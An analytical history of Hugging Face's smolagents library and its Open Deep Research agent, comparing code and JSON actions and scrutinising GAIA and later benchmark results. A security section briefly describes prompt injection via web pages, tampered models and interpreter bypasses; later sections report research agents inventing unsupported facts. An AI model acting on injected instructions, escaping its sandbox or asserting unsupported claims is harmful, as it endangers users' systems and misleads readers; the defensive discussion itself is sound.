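# Thomas Wolf and Hugging Face's open agents: smolagents and Open Deep Research

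## smolagents, December 2024: a small library for agents that write code

smolagents is an open-source Python library for building AI agents, meaning programs in which the output of a language model determines what happens next. Hugging Face, a company that runs a website (the Hub) where people share AI models, datasets and small applications, released version 1.0.0 on 31 December 2024. Most agent software of the time had the model name a function and its arguments in a structured text format. In smolagents the model usually writes a short piece of Python instead, and the library runs it. Five weeks after the release, a team at the company used smolagents to build Open Deep Research, a 24-hour attempt to reproduce an agent that OpenAI had just released for browsing the web and writing research reports.

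Thomas Wolf worked on both smolagents and Open Deep Research. He founded Hugging Face with Clément Delangue and Julien Chaumond in 2016, at first to make a chatbot app. He is its chief science officer. According to the World Economic Forum's short biography *Thomas Wolf*, he created the company's Transformers and Datasets libraries, holds a doctorate in statistical and quantum physics, and used to be a patent attorney.

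smolagents was a team's work, and Wolf was not its lead author. Hugging Face lists three authors for the launch post, *Introducing smolagents*: Aymeric Roucher, Merve Noyan and Wolf, in that order. The library has a separate author list. In early 2025 the citation on GitHub's *smolagents* page named Roucher, Wolf, Leandro von Werra and Erik Kaunismäki. The current one, in PyPI's *smolagents* entry (PyPI is the public index of Python packages), adds Albert Villanova del Moral in second place and puts Wolf third of five. Author lists cannot settle who wrote which lines of code, but Roucher comes first in all three.

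### Degrees of agency

The launch post defines agents as programs in which a model's output at least partly determines the order of steps, which a programmer fixes in advance in ordinary software. Roucher, Noyan and Wolf treat this control as a scale, from programs where the model has no influence on the flow to programs where one agent can start another.

| Level | What the model's output controls | An example |
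|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the flow; the program only uses the text | Summarizing each incoming e-mail |
| Router | Which of several fixed branches the program takes | Sending complaints to one desk and orders to another |
| Tool caller | Which function runs, and with what arguments | Looking up an order by its number |
| Multi-step agent | What the next step is, and whether there is one | Searching, reading and searching again until an answer turns up |
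| Multi-agent system | Whether one agent starts another | A manager agent handing a web search to a second agent |

On this view, a product is more or less of an agent depending on how much of its flow the model controls. smolagents is mainly for the bottom two rows.

InfoQ's *Hugging Face Smolagents is a Simple Library to Build LLM-Powered Agents* (2025) reports that the post also recommends an ordinary program over an agent if a fixed workflow fits every request, and more generally advises readers to "regularize towards not using any agentic behavior". The post says the fixed program will be 100% reliable, which is too generous, since ordinary programs have bugs too. The advice is still sound, because a model that chooses the steps can choose wrong ones, and a shop whose customers only ask for refunds or delivery dates gains nothing from taking that risk. An agent is worth considering only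 when requests can't be sorted into branches beforehand.

### The loop

A multi-step agent runs a loop, which the launch post shows in five lines of schematic Python. One question in the library's demonstration is how long a leopard at full speed would take to cross the Pont des Arts, a footbridge in Paris.

1. The program creates a memory, a list whose only entry is the user's task.
2. It checks whether to continue. In smolagents the loop stops once the agent calls a special function named `final_answer`; until then it keeps going.
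3. It sends the memory to the model, and the model writes the next action. Here that might be two web searches, one for the length of the bridge and one for the top speed of a leopard.
4. The framework, meaning the code around the model, executes the action and collects the observations: search results, printed values or error messages.
5. It appends the action and the observations to the memory and returns to the second step.

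If the searches return 155 meters and 58 kilometers an hour, both numbers are in memory at the next step, and the model can write a line of arithmetic and pass the result, a little under ten seconds, to `final_answer`. If a search fails, the error message is in memory instead, and the model can try another query. The model keeps nothing between steps, so it rereads the accumulated memory each time. Later steps therefore involve more text than earlier ones, and each step the agent saves means one fewer model call to pay for.

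The core logic is simple, and Hugging Face puts it at about a thousand lines. The company argues that a library is still useful because the small parts are easy to get wrong. The instructions to the model, the parser that extracts code from its reply and the interpreter that runs the code must all use the same format. The framework also logs errors and retries failed steps.

The user only has to supply a model and some tools. The model can be an open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, or a closed one that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic serves over the internet. Hugging Face had an interest in open-weight models. Roucher and colleagues tested several models as code agents on a mixture of questions from existing benchmarks and concluded that open models could rival the best closed ones. In a later version of their results chart, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1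 ranked first. Hugging Face ran the test itself on questions it selected, and newer models have long since overtaken the ones it tested.

A tool is a function that the agent may call, such as a web search or a file reader. Users can write their own tools in Python or import them, for example from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. The first example in Hugging Face's *smolagents* documentation is an agent with an empty tool list, which can still add up the numbers from 1 to 10 because it can write and run Python.

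That example uses `CodeAgent`, the library's main agent type. A second type, `ToolCallingAgent`, runs the same loop, but the model writes each action as a tool's name and arguments in JSON, a text format for structured data. OpenAI, Anthropic and others had settled on JSON for this purpose. This type of agent can act only through its tools, so without a calculator tool the model would have to add the numbers itself.

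### Why code

Hugging Face gives four reasons for preferring code, most fully in Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, a page of the library's documentation.

The first reason to write actions in code is composability. Code can nest function calls, repeat them in a loop, or define a routine once and reuse it. In one of the library's examples, an agent searches for three different news topics with a single three-line action. Second, code makes objects easier to handle. If a tool generates an image, a script can store it in a variable and pass it to the next tool, whereas a JSON action has no obvious place to keep the image. Third, code is more general than a fixed menu of tools, because programming languages are designed to express anything a computer can do. Finally, models' training data contains a great deal of code, so they can already write actions in this form.

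The first three are properties of the formats and will hold for any model. The fourth depends on how developers train their models, so a company that trains its model on large numbers of JSON tool calls can remove or reverse the advantage.

The team's February 2025 post on Open Deep Research gives an example of how composability reduces the number of steps. Suppose an agent has to carry out four parallel streams of five consecutive actions each. By the team's count, the model must write 20 separate actions in JSON, each in its own step, whereas in code it can write one script and finish in a single step.

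The figure of 20 turns assumes an interface that accepts one call per turn. Many interfaces let a model request several calls at once, so it can request the first action of all four streams in one turn, the second action of all four in the next, and finish in about five turns. A single script therefore saves 19 turns over the first kind of interface and about four over the second. To write that script, the model has to write all five actions of a stream before it has seen the result of the first. That is fine for downloading a table, filtering it and averaging a column. It doesn't work when the agent must read one page to know what to search for next, and in that case the code agent also has to stop and check the result after every action.

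### The CodeAct experiments and the 30 percent

The approach predates smolagents. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) called it CodeAct in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, and Hugging Face's documentation borrows its illustration of code actions from that paper. (Earlier researchers had used models to write control code for robots and game characters, but mostly with hand-made commands and little ability to adjust to what happened.) Wang and colleagues compared Python, JSON and plain text in a fixed pattern as action formats across 17 language models.

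Their first experiment isolated the effect of familiarity with the format. Each task from API-Bank, an existing set of tool-use problems, needed exactly one tool call, so loops and variables could not help. Most models did about as well with code as with the alternatives, or better. Open models did poorly with JSON. Llama-2-13b made 38.1% of its calls correctly in code and 8.5% in JSON. Closed models handled JSON better, and GPT-4-1106, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 from November 2023, scored 82.7% with JSON and 76.7% with code. Wang and colleagues suspect that the makers of the closed models had trained them specifically on JSON. Such training can undo the advantage that code gets from being common in training data.

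The second experiment tested what code adds when a task needs several tools. The researchers wrote a set of 82 tasks, M3ToolEval, in areas such as web browsing, finance and travel planning. The models got no worked examples and had at most ten turns per task. An answer counted only if it matched the solution exactly.

| Model | Solved, code | Solved, JSON | Average turns, code | Average turns, JSON |
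|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 74.4% | 52.4% | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 67.1% | 56.1% | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| Claude 2 | 54.9% | 39.0% | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 20.7% | 31.7% | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama-2-70b | 11.0% | 3.7% | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| Lemur-70b | 13.4% | 15.9% | 9.1 | 9.3 |

Code had the highest success rate, or tied for it, with 12 of the 17 models. GPT-4-1106 solved 61 of the 82 tasks in code and 43 in JSON, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This model had done better with JSON on single calls, so the gain very likely comes from combining calls and not from familiarity with Python. The results for open models are much weaker evidence. The best of them, Lemur-70b, solved 11 tasks with code and 13 with JSON, and several others solved few or none. So there was little evidence at the time that code would let open models do complicated work. Hugging Face's approach depended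 on better models, and some were available by the end of 2024.

Since the library's first weeks, Hugging Face has repeated the figure given in the project's README file, that code agents use "30% fewer steps" than agents that call tools in JSON, and thus make 30% fewer calls to the model. The February 2025 post attributes the figure to the CodeAct paper and describes it as an average, but Wang and colleagues gave it as a maximum, writing that CodeAct needs "up to 30% fewer actions". Their best case is GPT-4-1106, with 28% fewer turns than in JSON. Across all 17 models, the average is about 8.7 turns with code and 9.2 with JSON, a reduction of about 5%. A few models, including Claude Instant 1, needed slightly more turns with code.

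The 5% figure is also flawed, however. Weak models failed nearly every task and ran close to the ten-turn limit in every format, which narrows the gap between the averages. Turn counts also reflect success as well as efficiency, because a run ends early when the agent finds the right answer. If all of GPT-4-1106's failed runs lasted the full ten turns, its successful runs took about 4.0 turns with code and 5.4 with JSON, again a saving of a little over a quarter. This is only a rough check, because the two formats solved different sets of tasks. A saving of near 30% therefore looks plausible for a capable model on tasks that require combining many tools, compared with an interface that takes one call at a time. The paper does not support it as a general figure for code agents, but the README for version 1.26.0, from May 2026, still contains the 30% claim.

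For smolagents, success rates arguably matter more than the number of steps. Hugging Face's own main evidence is in that same February 2025 post, which reports that Open Deep Research scored 55% on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need browsing and file reading, and 33% when the team switched it from code to JSON.

### Running code that a model wrote

This design is risky because the computer runs programs that no person has read. The April 2025 documentation warned that `CodeAgent` runs the model's code on the user's own machine by default, and listed four ways this could go wrong. The model may write a harmful command by mistake. Someone may have tampered with the model. A web page may contain hostile instructions that enter the agent's memory when it reads the page, an attack called prompt injection. And if the agent is open to the public, a malicious user can try to make it run harmful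 code. Any of these could damage files, misuse paid services or give an attacker a way into a network. An agent that calls tools in JSON faces some of the same dangers, but it can act only through the functions on its list.

Hugging Face's first safeguard was its own interpreter, which breaks the model's code into elementary operations and executes them one at a time. It refuses to import packages the user has not authorized and stops after a set number of operations. The company said from early on that this was not completely secure, but its reference page *Python code executors* still described the interpreter as suitable for untrusted code in version 1.25.0. Hugging Face reversed that description with version 1.26.0 and now states that the interpreter "is not a security sandbox". piwheels' *smolagents* entry dates the two releases to 14 and 29 May 2026. Public security advisories, including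 OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026), rated critical, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), record weaknesses in the interpreter that could let code bypass its restrictions.

For real isolation, the current documentation recommends running the code in a sandbox, an environment separate from the user's machine. It lists four: Blaxel, E2B and Modal, which are commercial cloud services, and Docker, which users can run themselves. A fifth, built on WebAssembly, appears in the documentation for version 1.25.0 but not 1.26.0. Turning on a sandbox can take a single extra setting. In the simple setup, the user's machine still calls the model, sends the resulting code to the sandbox and gets back only the output, so passwords and access keys don't have to leave the machine.

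Systems of several agents were harder to isolate in this way, at least in the April 2025 version. An agent that starts a second agent inside the sandbox has to call a model from there, which requires an API key. The documented solution was to run the whole system inside the sandbox and pass the key in. This protects the user's files but puts the key in the same environment as the code that the models write. According to the documentation, "no solution will be 100% safe".

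Tools can also be code that the user has not read. People can publish tools on the Hub, and loading one downloads it and runs it locally. In its reference for the agent classes, Hugging Face tells users to inspect every such tool before loading it, as they would a software package from a stranger.

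## Open Deep Research, February 2025: a reproduction in 24 hours

On 2 February 2025 OpenAI added an agent called Deep Research to ChatGPT. A user asks for, say, a comparison of streaming services, and the agent spends 5 to 30 minutes searching the web, reading pages and PDFs and running Python before it returns a report with citations. At first only Pro subscribers could use it, up to 100 times a month. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) warned that the agent sometimes invents facts, has trouble telling authoritative sources from rumors, and often fails to convey how uncertain it is.

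OpenAI explained in general terms how it built the model, a version of its then-unreleased o3 reasoning model. It trained the model for this job with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The training covered whole research runs, including decisions to abandon a dead end and search again. OpenAI did not release the model, the training tasks or the surrounding code.

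Hugging Face published its answer on 4 February. In Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025), the team divided Deep Research into a language model and an agent framework. Strong models such as DeepSeek-R1 were already free to download, the team reasoned, and OpenAI had said little about its framework, so the framework was the piece that the public lacked. The team had some evidence that frameworks matter. In its own comparison, running a model inside smolagents raised the score by up to 60 points over the same kind of model working alone. It set itself 24 hours to build a framework for research and publish the code. (The post later speaks of a "24h+" sprint, so the work probably ran over a little.)

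This reasoning left out the training. The team described Deep Research's model as one that could be selected from OpenAI's existing list, but OpenAI had trained a special version of o3 to browse. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research aims to compress hours of online research into minutes*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called the product an "extremely simple agent" consisting of o3 with a browser and the ability to run Python. If Brockman was right, much of the product's strength came from the model, which no team could rebuild in a day. A good framework could still make up some of the difference, and the benchmark gives an idea of how much.

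### GAIA

Both companies reported results on GAIA, a test that Wolf had helped to create. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) wrote its 466 questions with paid annotators. The questions are easy to understand but tedious to answer, whereas many benchmarks of the time used problems that are hard for people, such as law exams. One of the simplest GAIA questions is how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website; the answer is 90.

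The questions come in three levels. Level 1 questions generally take no more than five steps and at most one tool. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools, and Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools. Every answer is a number, a few words or a short list, so a program can grade it by checking for a near-exact match. Two more annotators answered each question independently, and the researchers repaired or removed the questions people disagreed on. The annotators got 92% right, typically in 6 to 17 minutes per question. GPT-4 got 15% right with plugins the researchers picked by hand for each question.

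Mialon and colleagues withheld the answers to 300 questions and published the rest as a development set, now usually called the validation set. The version that later researchers use has 165 questions. All the scores Hugging Face compared in February 2025 come from this public set.

As an example of a hard question, Hugging Face chose one about fruit. It asks which of the fruits in a 2008 painting, "Embroidery from Uzbekistan", were on the October 1949 breakfast menu of the ocean liner that later served as a floating prop for the film *The Last Voyage*. An agent has to do the following:

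1. Find an image of the painting and identify the fruits in it.
2. Find out which ship the filmmakers used. It was the French liner Île de France.
3. Find a breakfast menu from that ship for October 1949.
4. Keep only the fruits that appear in both the painting and the menu.
5. List them in the plural, with commas, going clockwise around the painting from the 12 o'clock position.

A code agent can look for the painting and the ship in the same action, but it can't search for the menu until it knows the ship's name. Partly correct answers get no credit, so an agent that finds the right fruits but puts them in the wrong order scores zero. If an agent got each of the five steps right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would answer only about 59% of such questions correctly.

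GAIA is a good test of whether an agent can find and combine facts, but a much poorer test of Deep Research as a product, because people use Deep Research to write long reports. Mialon and colleagues acknowledged that real users ask vaguer questions and that a useful assistant would cite its sources, but they left out vague questions and citations because both are hard to grade. The score also doesn't depend on how the agent reached its answer. Hugging Face was trying to reproduce OpenAI's score on short factual questions, and a match would not have shown that the two systems write equally good reports.

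### The design

Open Deep Research is a smolagents code agent. Its two main tools are a text-based web browser, which lets the model read, scroll and search the text of a page, and a text inspector, which reads a range of file formats. The best run used o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

Both tools came from Magentic-One, an open-source agent system from Microsoft. The Hugging Face team changed them little because it wanted the highest score it could get with the least complexity. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate system, in which a lead agent, the Orchestrator, writes a plan, keeps a record of progress and assigns work to four other agents: one for the web, one for files, one that writes code and one that runs it. The web agent controls a real browser and works partly from screenshots. Performance fell by 31% when the researchers removed the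 Orchestrator's planning and records, and by 39% when they removed the file agent.

Open Deep Research's browser, file reader and model all came from elsewhere. A reader commenting on AlternativeTo's *Hugging Face releases open source rival to challenge OpenAI's Deep Research agent* objected that Hugging Face had merely connected Magentic-One to OpenAI's models and "added the glue". The objection is partly right, but Hugging Face used smolagents instead of the Orchestrator, the component that coordinates Magentic-One, and the team's results suggest that this choice made a considerable difference.

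### The scores

The main result was 55.15% on the validation set at pass@1, which allows the agent one attempt at each question. Hugging Face gave only the total, but *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), the Jingdong CHO-EI Team's report on a later agent, breaks it down by level, in percentages that convert exactly into numbers of questions.

| System | Level 1 (53 questions) | Level 2 (86) | Level 3 (26) | All 165 |
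|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | 74.3% | 69.1% | 47.6% | 67.4% |
| h2oGPTe | 67.9% | 67.4% | 42.3% | 63.6% |
| Open Deep Research, code | 67.9% (36 right) | 53.5% (46 right) | 34.6% (9 right) | 55.2% (91 right) |
| Magentic-One | – | – | – | about 46% |
| Open Deep Research, JSON | – | – | – | 33% |

OpenAI's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of questions, which suggests that the company averaged over several runs. The average equals about 111 correct answers, 20 more than Open Deep Research got. About 13 of those 20 are in Level 2. Roucher thought web browsing was the main thing to improve, and that may be right, but Fourney and colleagues point out that many Level 2 questions have attached files. Weak file handling could therefore also explain part of the gap, and so could the difference between o1 and a version of o3 trained to do research.

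With only 165 questions, luck has a noticeable effect. The usual 95% margin of error for a score of 55.15% is

1.96 × √(0.5515 × 0.4485 / 165) ≈ 0.076,

or 7.6 percentage points either way, so the range runs from about 47.6% to 62.7%. Fourney and colleagues compared agents with a z-test, which divides the difference between two scores by its standard error and treats a result above 1.96 as significant. By the same test, the gap between Open Deep Research and Deep Research comes to about 2.3, so it is probably real. The lead over Magentic-One comes to about 1.7, which is suggestive but falls short of the threshold. (The test treats the scores as independent samples. Since the agents answered the same questions, a comparison question by question could detect smaller differences.)

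Another problem is that the answers to the same 165 questions are public. OpenAI found that they had spread widely online and blocked several websites so that its agent could not look them up. Hugging Face did not mention a similar block in its post. Developers can also tune a system to questions whose answers they can see, even without meaning to. Fourney and colleagues reported 38% for Magentic-One on the 300 questions with secret answers, compared with the 46% or so that Hugging Face cited for the validation set. If both figures refer to the same version, Magentic-One scored about eight points lower on the secret questions. Hugging Face conceded that nobody knew how Deep Research would do on those questions. The same was true of its own agent, which scored 55% on the public ones.

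Hugging Face also announced that its agent was the best open solution and the best pass@1 solution submitted so far. The first claim fits the figures. The second is doubtful because h2oGPTe, a commercial agent, had already scored 63.64%, which OpenAI listed as the previous record and the Jingdong team lists as a pass@1 score. The second claim could still be correct if h2oGPTe used several attempts per question.

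### Code against JSON

Hugging Face credited most of its improvement over Magentic-One to letting the agent write its actions in code. The comparison can't establish this, because the systems also used different models. Fourney and colleagues ran Magentic-One on GPT-4o, in one version together with a preview of o1, while Open Deep Research used the final o1, a newer model.

The team's other comparison is more informative. When it switched the same setup from code to JSON, the score fell from 55% to 33%, or from 91 correct answers to about 55. The difference is far too large to attribute to chance (the z-test gives about 4.2). It is also close to the 22-point gap for GPT-4-1106 in the CodeAct experiments.

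The cause of the drop is less clear. A JSON agent can act only through its tools, and Hugging Face did not say whether this one had a tool for running Python. If it did not, the drop reflects the loss of the ability to run code as well as the change of format. One reason to suspect this is that the JSON version scored 33%, 13 points below Magentic-One, which had an agent for running code, even though the JSON version presumably had the stronger model. The prompts may also have suited code better after a day of work on the code agent. Code probably did help a good deal, but part of the 22-point gap may come from other differences between the two setups.

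### How open it was

The code was public from the first day, while OpenAI offered nothing comparable for Deep Research. Hugging Face's *Open Deep Research* page gives the commands for downloading and installing the code, so anyone could read and change the model's instructions and tools.

Hugging Face called the system "an entirely open agent" in its announcement, but a few lines later said that the 55% was "powered by o1", a closed model that OpenAI charges for and can change or withdraw. The reproduction's best result therefore depended on OpenAI, whose product it was reproducing. Mialon and colleagues had warned in the GAIA paper that when a company changes a model behind an interface, nobody can repeat an earlier test.

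Roucher defended the choice in an interview with the news site Ars Technica. He had also tried DeepSeek-R1, which did worse. Tangermann's *Researchers Replicate OpenAI's Hot New AI Tool in 24 Hours* quotes him as saying o1 "worked well" and reports his hope that open-R1, Hugging Face's attempt to recreate DeepSeek-R1 in the open, might soon work better. He also said that users can swap in any other model, so the system allows for a fully open version.

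That reply is correct about the software, but it doesn't show that the agent would score as well with the new model. Hugging Face's post gave no GAIA figure for the agent with R1 and listed tests with open models as future work. The choice of model can matter a great deal. In the later *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the same framework scored 62.8% with GPT-5 and 37.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In February 2025, Hugging Face had shown that an open framework around a closed model could get within about 12 points of Deep Research. It had not yet shown this for a system that people could run entirely on their own machines, which it hoped for at the end of the post.

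### Reception and limits

Some of the press coverage missed this distinction. The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* reported that Hugging Face relied on open-source language models while OpenAI used its own o3. This is wrong for the run that scored 55%. The mistake is understandable, because the text of Hugging Face's post praises open models and never states which model produced the result. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's powerful 'Deep Research' upgrade got an open source replica* claimed that the project had "already matched the benchmark performance" of OpenAI's product, although the scores it gave further down were 55.15% for Hugging Face and 67.36% for OpenAI.

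The outlets also disagreed about who was in charge. The Decoder described the team as led by Wolf, while Tangermann wrote that Aymeric Roucher had led the research. On Hacker News, Roucher described himself more modestly as "maintainer of smolagents and part of the team who built this". Roucher may have directed the daily work, with Wolf as the senior person on the project, but neither article explains why it named one man rather than the other as leader.

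The team said its browser could handle only text, and expected that matching Deep Research would require an agent that could see a page and operate it with a mouse and keyboard, as OpenAI's Operator did. It also wanted to support more file formats. Roucher wrote that Open Deep Research was "not a production app" and would need to be faster and easier to use to become one.

One user of the public demo reported queues of more than 100 people, and another waited about an hour for each attempt. Several users then got an error because the agent had collected more text than the model could accept. The limit was 128,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and two of the failed requests contained 419,624 and 709,582. An agent that adds every observation to its memory will run into this problem if it reads enough long pages and nothing shortens them. Neowin's *Hugging Face makes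 big progress on open-source Deep Research rival* also reported a token error, and the reviewer for Tom's Guide got an error message instead of an answer.

The Decoder lists other open versions of Deep Research by the developers dzhng and assafelovic and by the company Jina AI. Hugging Face planned to study how their approaches differed.

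## How the projects' claims fared in later tests, 2025 to 2026

In the winter of 2024–25, Hugging Face claimed that the framework around a model accounts for much of an agent's performance, that agents do better when they write their actions as code rather than JSON, and that open-weight models can replace closed ones. Its evidence was a few comparisons, some from a project that lasted about a day. Other researchers have since tested all three claims, in several cases on Open Deep Research.

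### The framework

The largest set of results comes from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which a Princeton-led team published in October 2025 to compare agents under equal conditions and record the cost of each run. The team ran Open Deep Research on GAIA's 165 public questions. The leaderboard's page on the agent, *HF Open Deep Research*, now lists 15 runs, some of which use the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Scores range from 19.4% with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 62.8% with GPT-5. The GPT-5 run cost about $360, or a little over $2 per question.

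With GPT-5, the agent answered 103 questions correctly, 12 more than Hugging Face's own run with o1 in February 2025 and about eight fewer than OpenAI's Deep Research at that time. Most of the gain came from Level 2 questions, according to the leaderboard's *GAIA Benchmark* page. The 12-question difference could still be chance, but the 43-point range across all the runs is too large for that and shows how much the score depends on the model.

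Measuring how much depends on the framework requires testing the same model in a different agent. The Princeton team also tested a generalist agent that it had built on smolagents, with general-purpose tools and prompts so that the agent could attempt several benchmarks. Twelve model settings have GAIA scores in both agents.

| Model | Open Deep Research | Generalist agent | Difference in points |
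|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.9% | 74.5% | +44 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high reasoning | 25.5% | 68.5% | +43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high reasoning | 30.9% | 70.9% | +40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 35.8% | 64.2% | +28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.0% | 56.4% | +19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4% | 32.7% | +13 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 47.9% | 58.2% | +10 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.5% | 36.4% | +8 |
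| DeepSeek R1 | 24.9% | 30.3% | +5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 49.7% | −1 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 55.8% | 54.5% | −1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.6% | 30.3% | −27 |

The team ran most agents only once, so differences below about 11 points may be noise. The larger differences are strong evidence that the code around a model matters. For each of Open Deep Research's 15 runs, the leaderboard lists a run of the generalist agent that scored at least as high and cost less. The page *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* lists one example where the generalist agent scored 74.5% for $178, while Open Deep Research scored 30.9% for $452. The team found the opposite on two other benchmarks, where agents designed for the task usually beat the generalist.

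The results are much better for smolagents. Both agents use the library, so the gap between them comes from the tools, prompts and structure that developers added to it. The generalist agent's 74.5% is the highest GAIA score on the leaderboard and exceeds the 67.4% that OpenAI reported for Deep Research, although the generalist agent used a newer model.

Claude Opus 4.1 scored 28.5% in Open Deep Research, half the score of Opus 4, which Anthropic had released three months earlier. The paper does not explain the drop. The team searched agents' logs for the causes of failures on several benchmarks, but not on GAIA.

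The gap is about 48 questions, far too many for chance. Opus 4.1 is not a weak model either, since the page *Claude Opus 4.1 High (August 2025)* lists 68.5% for it in the generalist agent. Provider rate limits are a less likely explanation given what the run cost. The team warns that these limits make some agents fail silently, and that the benchmark counts those failures as wrong answers. But the Opus 4.1 run cost $1,307, more than three quarters as much as the Opus 4 run, so the model must have processed a great deal of text.

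It may be more useful to ask why Opus 4 did well, since the other six runs of Claude models in Open Deep Research all scored between 25% and 37%. My best guess is that most Claude models were a poor match for the agent's prompts or expected output format. Other researchers could check this in the logs, which are available for download.

Yen, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) analyzed Open Deep Research's logs in *Lost in the Maze*. They gave several frameworks the same model, OpenAI's o3, and 300 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that take people more than ten minutes of searching to find. Without tools, o3 answered 17.0% correctly. With Open Deep Research, it answered 20.0% correctly, at about six times the cost. On 300 expert-level questions from another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, o3 scored 18.3% alone and 17.7% with the agent.

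The version they tested has a manager agent that can send a second agent to search the web. Each agent can take up to 20 turns. The manager often used the second agent poorly and answered too early, and in 10% of cases the system used no tools. On average it made only 8.4 tool calls per BrowseComp question. When it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, 96% of those answers contained statements unsupported by anything it had read.

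Yen and colleagues then built a simpler framework, SLIM. Its search tool returns only titles, URLs and short snippets, and a separate tool fetches the most relevant section of a page the model picks. The model periodically replaces the history of the run with a summary. SLIM scored 45.0% on BrowseComp at about the same cost as Open Deep Research, and 56.0% with a larger budget. A framework could therefore add 39 points to what o3 achieved alone, compared with the three points that Open Deep Research added. The 39-point gain makes Hugging Face's claim of "up to 60 points" believable as a best case.

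Open Deep Research did badly with o3 in both studies, and its GAIA score with that model was only 32.7%. The studies' results for Claude differ. Yen and colleagues found the agent competitive only with Claude Sonnet 4, but the leaderboard has no GAIA score for the agent with that model. This makes it hard to generalize about which models suit the agent.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the effect of frameworks more systematically, and registered his predictions before collecting the data. He ran five models on the 139 public questions of Levels 1 and 2, three times each, in three frameworks. None of them was smolagents:

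- ReAct, the standard loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting.
- A planner that divides up the task, an actor that carries out the parts and a rater that checks progress.
- A planner that writes a complete plan without tools, followed by an executor that works from it.

The largest gap between the best and worst framework was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on Level 2, excluding runs that a software defect interrupted. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The defect mostly affected the two frameworks with planners, so counting the interrupted runs as wrong understates how well those frameworks work, but excluding the runs changes the mix of questions.

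The ReAct agent also had different tools. It used a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. ReAct was the weakest framework for Opus 4.7 on Level 2, so its tools may explain some of the 28-point gap. The gap between the best and worst of three frameworks can never be negative, so random variation alone would produce one. Small gaps, such as the 4 to 6 points for GPT-5.5, are therefore weak evidence that the framework matters.

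The results did not support Starace's expectation that better models would depend less on their framework. On Level 2, excluding interrupted runs, Opus 4.7 gained more from planning than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. On Level 1, the smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the largest gap, at 23 points with every run counted. Hugging Face was therefore right that frameworks matter, and there is little sign so far that the effect disappears as models improve. But a framework that helps one model can hold back another, so a team cannot assume that its framework will provide the same benefit with its next model.

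The leaderboard also covers CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.3% in the generalist agent, 37.8% in an agent designed for the benchmark and 62.2% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### Code and JSON

In August 2026, Patel, Sen and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers compared the two formats in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*. They tested 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a function-calling benchmark. Each task consists of a request and a list of available functions, and the model has to call the right ones with the right arguments. Each model did every task twice, writing the calls once in JSON and once in a Python script.

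Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models. Two versions of GPT-5.6 gained more than 10 points each. Yet the average over all models was slightly higher with JSON, at 78.6% against 77.0%, because three OpenAI models did very badly with code:

| Model | JSON | Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Average of the other 11 models | 78.0% | 82.3% |

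These three models often wrote a backslash and the letter n where a Python script needs a real line break. Those two characters stand for a line break inside a quoted string, but Python does not accept them between lines of a program, so scripts written this way stopped with a syntax error and scored zero. The instructions had explicitly required real line breaks.

This fault probably matters less in smolagents. In the test, the model had to put its script inside a command and pass the command to a tool, which makes it easy to get quotation marks and line breaks wrong. A `CodeAgent` writes its code as ordinary text, and the library extracts it. Patel and colleagues also ended each attempt after one script, whereas smolagents would return the syntax error to the model and let it try again. GPT-4o's fall of 27 points is therefore stronger evidence of a problem with how a framework passes code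 than of a problem with code as a format.

The same caution applies to the other 11 results. Each function in the test only returned the arguments it received. One task was to find the circumference of a circle with a radius of 7, and then the perimeter of a square whose sides have that length. The circumference function returned only the number 7, so the model had to write the formula itself and pass the result to the next function. This was possible with a known formula, but no model can work out in advance what a web search will return.

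This test shows that most recent models can write function calls in Python about as reliably as in JSON, whereas GPT-4 did better with JSON on single calls in the earlier CodeAct experiments. The test does not measure whether a model can read results, notice that a search has failed and change the plan, all of which a long research task requires.

Code had a clearer advantage when a task required many calls at once. Using JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 made every call on tasks of up to 70 calls, left some out at 72, and failed completely at 100. It made all 100 when it used code. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 calls even in JSON. For 48 calls, code used about 3,500 tokens and JSON about 5,100. On 52 tasks with chains of dependent calls, code matched or beat JSON for only half of the models.

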